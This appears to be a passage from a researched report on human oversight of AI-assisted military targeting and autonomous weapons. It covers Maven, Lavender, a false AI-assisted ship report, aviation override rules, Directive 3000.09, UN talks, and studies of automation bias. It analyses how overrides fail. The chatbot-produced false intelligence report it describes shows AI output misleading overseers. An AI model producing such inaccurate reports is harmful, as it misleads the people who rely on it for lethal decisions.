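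But the rules had also changed nine months earlier, in March 2017, when President Trump designated parts of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) had itself reported that the designation removed a rule requiring near certainty before a strike. Amnesty International's *The Hidden US War in Somalia* says reported air strikes increased dramatically after the designation.

Looser rules for strikes could produce the same rise in civilian deaths without AI. Suppose the military carries out 10 strikes a year and kills 5 civilians, and then new rules raise the number of strikes to 40. If nothing else changes, the strikes now kill 20 civilians a year. If the algorithms were introduced at the same time, a before-and-after comparison would show deaths rising fourfold. Calculating deaths per strike would remove the effect of the larger number of strikes, but not the effect of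 a lower standard of certainty, which could also make each strike more dangerous to civilians.

The official counts might also understate any rise in civilian deaths. Experts told The Intercept in 2020 that the military may have counted more dead civilians as combatants under the relaxed standards.

To attribute the harm to Maven, a researcher would need to compare strikes that used the algorithms with strikes that didn't, in the same months and under the same rules, which only the military could do at present. The Somalia analysis is therefore weak evidence that AI caused more deaths. It is better evidence against the claim that AI has already made strikes safer, because anyone who makes that claim should be able to name a campaign where AI did so.

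### Lavender and Gospel

The most disputed claims about short reviews come from Israel's war in Gaza, where the military used two systems to help produce targets. Gospel suggests buildings and other structures, and Lavender covers people suspected of belonging to armed groups.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza. With an AI system, he said, it had produced 100 a day and attacked half of them. Most later reporting doesn't distinguish, as he did, between targets produced and targets attacked.

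In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that they said had at one stage marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving it, mainly to check that the person was a man. According to the report, the military approved wide use of the system after checking a sample by hand and finding it right about 90% of the time.

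At that rate, a list of 37,000 people would include about 3,700 with no such link. The officer's figure of 20 seconds is also close to the 17 seconds in the illustration, but it is one man's recollection of what he did, and the 17 seconds is only the result of a division.

The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and that analysts had to examine each target independently. A database that cross-references records and attaches a score to a name could fit both the military's description and the officers'. Neither the officers' memories nor the military's statement of its rules can settle whether analysts actually examined each target.

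Later reporting disputes the first accounts. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2024 Washington Post investigation by Elizabeth Dwoskin and consider it "likely incorrect" that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike after Lavender generated a target. They write that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that commanders were willing to accept. They make these points in a footnote, relying on other people's reporting rather than new evidence, and call the controversy beyond the scope of their paper.

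If they are right, the important human decision came before the review. A commander who accepts a lower confidence level adds thousands of names at once, and more of them will be wrong. An analyst who later checks one name can only remove that name, and can't easily use an override to change the confidence level. This account shifts responsibility from the software and the analysts to whoever set the level, but it doesn't imply that fewer people were wrongly marked.

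### What a commander can check

The military's first argument for these systems is that people keep final authority over strikes. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, says AI helps his staff sift vast amounts of data in seconds so that leaders can make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", but that people decide what to strike and when. Pentagon policy also requires people to select all targets.

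That authority is real, and it sometimes prevents mistakes. In spring 2026, an analyst used an AI chatbot to help produce an intelligence report that a Chinese ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*, which relays a CNN investigation, US forces were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were already in the air. Officials then looked more closely, found that the report was false and called off the operation.

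This is a rare public example of a correct rejection. The officials were dealing with a single report and the prospect of a confrontation with China, so they had good reason to check it carefully. One building on a list of a thousand doesn't get that attention unless its entry stands out, and the school's entry looked like all the others.

The case based on staff and speed is stronger. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of the best-known American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Results from exercises may not hold in war, and matching the cell's output doesn't show that the smaller team made as few mistakes. But the old way of working also left little time for careful review. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says that staff used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing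 it.

Taken literally, that is less than two minutes of analysis in an hour's work. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could spend the hour analysing one target thoroughly, or analyse 33 targets for less than two minutes each. The software permits either, so the commander chooses the pace. In February 2026, the order for an overwhelming first assault pushed CENTCOM towards analysing more targets in less time.

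Thorough review would not cancel the staff savings. Suppose a reviewer spent 30 minutes on each of 5,000 targets a day, checking a current image and a source outside the targeting database. That would require about 104 reviewers on duty at any time, or a little over 300 people on eight-hour shifts, which is far more than 20 but far fewer than 2,000. At the actual pace of strikes in Iran, about 342 a day, about seven reviewers on duty would be enough.

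The Pentagon has not been hiring at that rate for oversight. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) cites a government audit showing that the office in charge of overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts as of February 2026. The office's staff would not review individual targets even at full strength, but the vacancies suggest that checking is a low priority for the department.

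The remaining argument is that software makes mistakes quicker to correct. A correction to an entry in a shared system can reach every user at once, and a program can search thousands of other entries for the same fault. Palantir's new tools are meant to do this. That is an advantage over paper files and separate databases, where the 2019 note about the school went unread for seven years.

But people first have to find out what went wrong and tell the others. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a major strike. A US official told him that an independent investigation had replaced it, and that the investigators had given their findings to CENTCOM in April. Cohen's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators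 had learned from interviews, although other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used the information.

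## Which rules and designs keep an override usable?

Many rules govern human control of aircraft and weapons. An override requires a control, time, information and authority. Most of the rules cover the control, but hardly any guarantee the time to use it. In the Iran campaign, commanders decided how long a reviewer could spend on each target, and no law sets a minimum.

### Disconnecting an autopilot

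Aviation has the most exact requirements. Section 25.1329 of the US airworthiness standards, which the European specifications closely follow, requires a quick disconnect control on each pilot's control wheel, within reach while the pilot is flying. The cockpit must show which mode the autopilot is in, and a selector switch's position doesn't count as showing it. When the autopilot disconnects, each pilot must get a warning light and sound that differ from all other warnings.

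Pilots may also push or pull on the controls against the autopilot, and the autopilot must not create a hazard when they do. A 1994 crash at Nagoya, Japan, shows why. The first officer of a China Airlines A300 accidentally selected go-around mode while landing. He then pushed the nose down to continue the approach, while the autopilot moved the stabiliser to raise it. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply and stalled, killing 264 people.

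The section requires that a malfunctioning autopilot not endanger the aircraft, assuming that the pilot starts correcting it within "a reasonable period of time". The designer therefore has to show that the aircraft can survive the pilot's delay. This is a good model for a rule on overriding, but it works only if the assumed delay is realistic, unlike the four seconds Boeing allowed for MCAS.

The autopilot rule also didn't cover MCAS, which worked only in manual flight. Section 25.672, which covers other automatic flight controls, requires that pilots be able to initially counter a failure without exceptional skill or strength, either by switching the system off or by moving the flight controls in the normal direction. Under that wording, a cutout switch can satisfy the rule even if pulling back on the column doesn't stop the system.

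A separate US operating rule makes the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft and allows that pilot to break other flight rules as far as an emergency requires.

### EASA's levels of AI

EASA classifies AI in aviation partly by how much authority the user keeps. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning has six levels.

| Level | Role of the AI | Authority the user keeps |
|---|---|---|
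| 1A | Helps the user take in or analyse information | Full |
| 1B | Helps the user choose an action | Full |
| 2A | Cooperates on tasks that the user directs | Full |
| 2B | Collaborates and shares decisions with the user | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person as a safeguard | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None |

Level 3A is the weak point because a person who steps in only after an alert will also miss any error that the software fails to detect. The classification describes authority well but sets no minimum time for using it.

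EASA's guidance so far concentrates on levels 1 and 2, as does a proposal for more formal specifications that it opened for comment in November 2025. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it. The EU's AI Act is binding and more explicit. It requires that people overseeing high-risk AI can disregard the AI's output or stop it, and that they stay aware of automation bias. But the act excludes military systems and applies to aircraft only through aviation rules that must take its requirements into account.

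### The Pentagon's directive

Directive 3000.09 binds the US military. The Pentagon revised it in January 2023, and Kahn and colleagues still cited that version as US policy in May 2026.

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets by itself. An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". By these definitions, Patriot would be semi-autonomous in semi-automatic mode and operator-supervised in automatic mode.

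The last definition includes time, since a veto that arrives after the damage doesn't qualify. But the directive doesn't specify a number of seconds or define "unacceptable". It does require an interface that trained operators can readily understand, feedback on the system's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". US officials told UN talks in 2018 that "appropriate" is a flexible term, and that a commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to activate a weapon. People often misread the phrase as requiring a person to approve every attack. Senior officials can approve an autonomous weapon that operates without operator supervision, after one review before development and another before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense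 can waive both reviews if there is an urgent military need.

The directive doesn't define how much thought selecting a target requires, even for a semi-autonomous weapon, so the Army targeter who kept clicking "accept" was still selecting targets.

### The duty to cancel an attack

News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) points out that existing humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, although countries have not agreed on a dedicated protocol. Part of that law, Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, comes close to a duty to override. It requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military.

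The duty to cancel depends on what is apparent to the people involved. If a filter has removed the evidence, or the database is out of date, they may not know they should stop. The article also does not specifically require a weapon to have an abort control.

The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* recommends more but is not binding. Kahn and colleagues report that nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. It recommends training personnel well enough to understand a system's limits and reduce the risk of automation bias. It also recommends safeguards, such as a way to deactivate a system that behaves unexpectedly.

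### What the UN talks agreed

A UN group of governmental experts (GGE) has produced more detailed wording on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text*, covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. It does not cover software such as Maven when a person approves each strike, although automation bias is a particular danger in such cases.

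The draft uses "must" and "prohibited" mainly for duties that humanitarian law already contains, such as not attacking civilians. It uses "should" for measures that would help an operator override a weapon, including understandable interfaces, training, and limits on the weapon's targets, area, duration and number of engagements. States should also ensure that someone can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon can destroy or disable itself. That wording would allow a weapon with a self-destruct timer and no abort control.

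The wording on automation bias also changed. Kahn and colleagues quote a May 2025 version under which states would "detect, correct or mitigate" it, while the December version has "prevent and mitigate, as much as possible". The later wording drops detection, which would have required armed forces to look for bias among their own operators. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, wanted these measures to be legal requirements, and in its *Box IV* (2026) it asked states to delete a phrase that distinguished them from legal obligations.

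The December wording is only a guide to what states adopted in September, because UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a newer draft from June 2026 and two drafts of the final report. One later change replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate supported the change because the older phrase could suggest that human control continues while a weapon operates, according to an automatic transcript (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026).

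The group adopted its report by consensus. In the United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria complained that negotiators had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute. Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the United Nations record that, in its reading, the text created no new obligations, "must" reflected only existing ones, and nothing in the text required constant direct human control.

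The review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. Countries gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said a binding agreement was still possible. Reaching one will be difficult because the convention works by consensus, so any of its 128 members can block a stricter rule, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

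The table compares what each set of rules provides for an operator.

| Rule | Legal force | Control | Time | Information | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation rules | Binding | Yes | An assumed pilot delay | Autopilot mode and disconnect warning | Yes |
| EASA's AI levels | Guidance | Varies by level | No minimum | Explanations for the user | Ranked by level |
| Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the US military | Yes, if operator-supervised | Before "unacceptable" damage | System status | "Appropriate" judgment |
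| Article 57 | Binding on parties to the protocol | None specified | None specified | Feasible checks of the target | Duty to cancel |
| Political Declaration | Not binding | Recommended | None specified | Training | None specified |
| UN draft, December 2025 | No new duties | Recommended, or self-destruct | "Timely" | Recommended | Responsible chain of command |

### Training with a faulty aid

The declaration and the UN draft both recommend measures against automation bias, but neither specifies a method. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested one in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. They had 24 people run a simulated process-control system with an aid that diagnosed faults. All knew the aid could make mistakes, but only some saw it give wrong diagnoses during training.

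Participants could request the raw readings needed to check each diagnosis, and Bahner and colleagues counted how many they looked at. Those who had seen the aid fail checked more readings than those who had only been warned, but still not enough to verify every diagnosis. When the aid later gave wrong advice, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. Access to source data therefore didn't ensure that people used it.

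The experiment had only 12 people in each of two groups. At that size, a standard test has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.2 standard deviations, which is very large. The experiment gives much better evidence that training changes how people check than that training prevents accidents.

This training takes simulator time, but during a mission it adds only the extra checking to an operator's workload. It can also lead trainees to expect too many failures. If an aid is wrong once in 100 cases but fails twice in 20 during training, trainees see ten times the real failure rate. Instructors need to tell them this, or trainees may start rejecting good advice.

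Another approach is to return the task to the operator now and then. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested this in *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*. Participants flew a simulator for three 30-minute sessions while automation monitored the engines. Those who took over the engine task for ten minutes midway through detected more automation failures afterwards than those who never did. This adds ten minutes of extra work in 90, and a crew would have to choose a quiet period for it.

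In *Automation Bias and Errors: Are Crews Better Than Individuals?* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that adding a second crew member reduced neither omission errors, where people miss events the automation hasn't reported, nor commission errors, where they follow its wrong directives. Training about automation bias reduced only commission errors. Staff at Minab apparently relied on the absence of a warning, which resembles an omission error.

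### Showing how confident the system is

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) returned to aircraft icing in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*. Thirty instructor pilots flew a simulator with an imperfect decision aid. Some knew only the aid's overall reliability, while others saw its confidence updated continuously. The pilots who saw the updates had fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working.

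The pilots had another display to watch, which is a drawback when they have only seconds to respond. The confidence figure also has to be accurate. A system could show high confidence that a building matches its database entry when the entry is years out of date.

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues found no sign that the type of display changed the trade-off between routine performance and recovery from failure. But dividing its 18 varied experiments by display type leaves few in each group, so the analysis had little power to detect such an effect and doesn't show that displays don't matter.

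### Judging before seeing the advice

Operators who commit to an answer before seeing the system's at least form an independent view. Fogliato and colleagues tested this approach with 19 veterinary radiologists in *Who Goes First?* (2022). Those who recorded a provisional reading of an X-ray before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. The extra step therefore reduced reliance on the AI but did not make the radiologists better at telling good advice from bad.

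*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three ways to make people think when an AI advises them: having them decide before seeing the advice, wait for it, or request it. The 199 participants chose healthier ingredients for meals with the AI's help. As a group, the three designs reduced overreliance compared with only showing an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, so a military staff would probably want to switch them off.

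The radiologists took no longer when they answered first, probably because they had to examine the X-ray anyway. A reviewer who would otherwise only glance at a target would need more time. If each independent judgment took two extra minutes, reviewing 5,000 targets a day would take another 167 hours of work, or about seven more reviewers on duty around the clock. At 342 targets a day, it would take about 11 more hours.

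### Explanations that persuade too well

In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues asked students whether pictures of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. Students lost trust in an automated aid after seeing it make mistakes, even if it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted, so the explanation reduced algorithm aversion but encouraged automation bias.

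Explanations can help when they make an answer easy to check. In five studies with 731 participants, people solved mazes with help from an AI. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports that they relied less on wrong advice when the explanation made checking it much easier than solving the maze themselves.

"Matches known military sites" is a poor explanation because it gives a target reviewer nothing to verify. "Listed as a barracks; last image checked in 2016" would prompt the reviewer to look at a newer image. The reviewer can read that line in seconds but needs permission to take the minutes required to act on it.

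### When waiting is more dangerous

None of these checks helps much if an operator has only a few seconds. At the UN talks in 2026, negotiators considered wording, apparently from Ireland, under which people would keep the capacity to act on their judgment "throughout the operation of the system", which would have been close to a general right to override. According to the UN transcript, Singapore's delegate objected that air defences can have only seconds to respond to incoming threats, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully.

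Singapore is right about the fastest attacks but not about air defence in general. In the earlier example of a ship under attack, the operator still had 49 seconds to respond to the slower missile. A rule could require a usable veto wherever there is time for one. The US directive does not require the senior reviews for operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, but an operator must still be able to end an engagement.

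Whether a ship should fire without consent depends on what else is in the sky. Suppose a missile that nobody stops would kill 30 people on average, and the ship has to fire or hold with no more time to check. If the only other possibility is a friendly jet with two people on board, firing costs fewer lives on average when

chance of a missile × 30 > chance of a friendly jet × 2

This is true whenever the chance of a missile is above about 6%. If the other possibility is an airliner carrying 290 people, the chance must be above 91%. The law requires more than this crude comparison of expected deaths, but the comparison shows that automatic fire may be justified in empty airspace and reckless under an air route.

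A commander can usually find out about air routes and friendly flights before switching the system to automatic. The International Committee of the Red Cross's delegate took a similar view of control at the UN talks, saying that the law doesn't necessarily require direct control over the weapon, but does require people to control its effects in each attack. The organisation's working paper, ICRC (2026), recommends restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature and banning those that target people directly.

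Limits set in advance also have drawbacks. If a battery had to return to semi-automatic mode after two launches, a false track could trigger at most two launches before someone had to approve a third. But in an attack by ten real missiles, the crew would have to approve the other eight launches by hand, with perhaps a few seconds for each.
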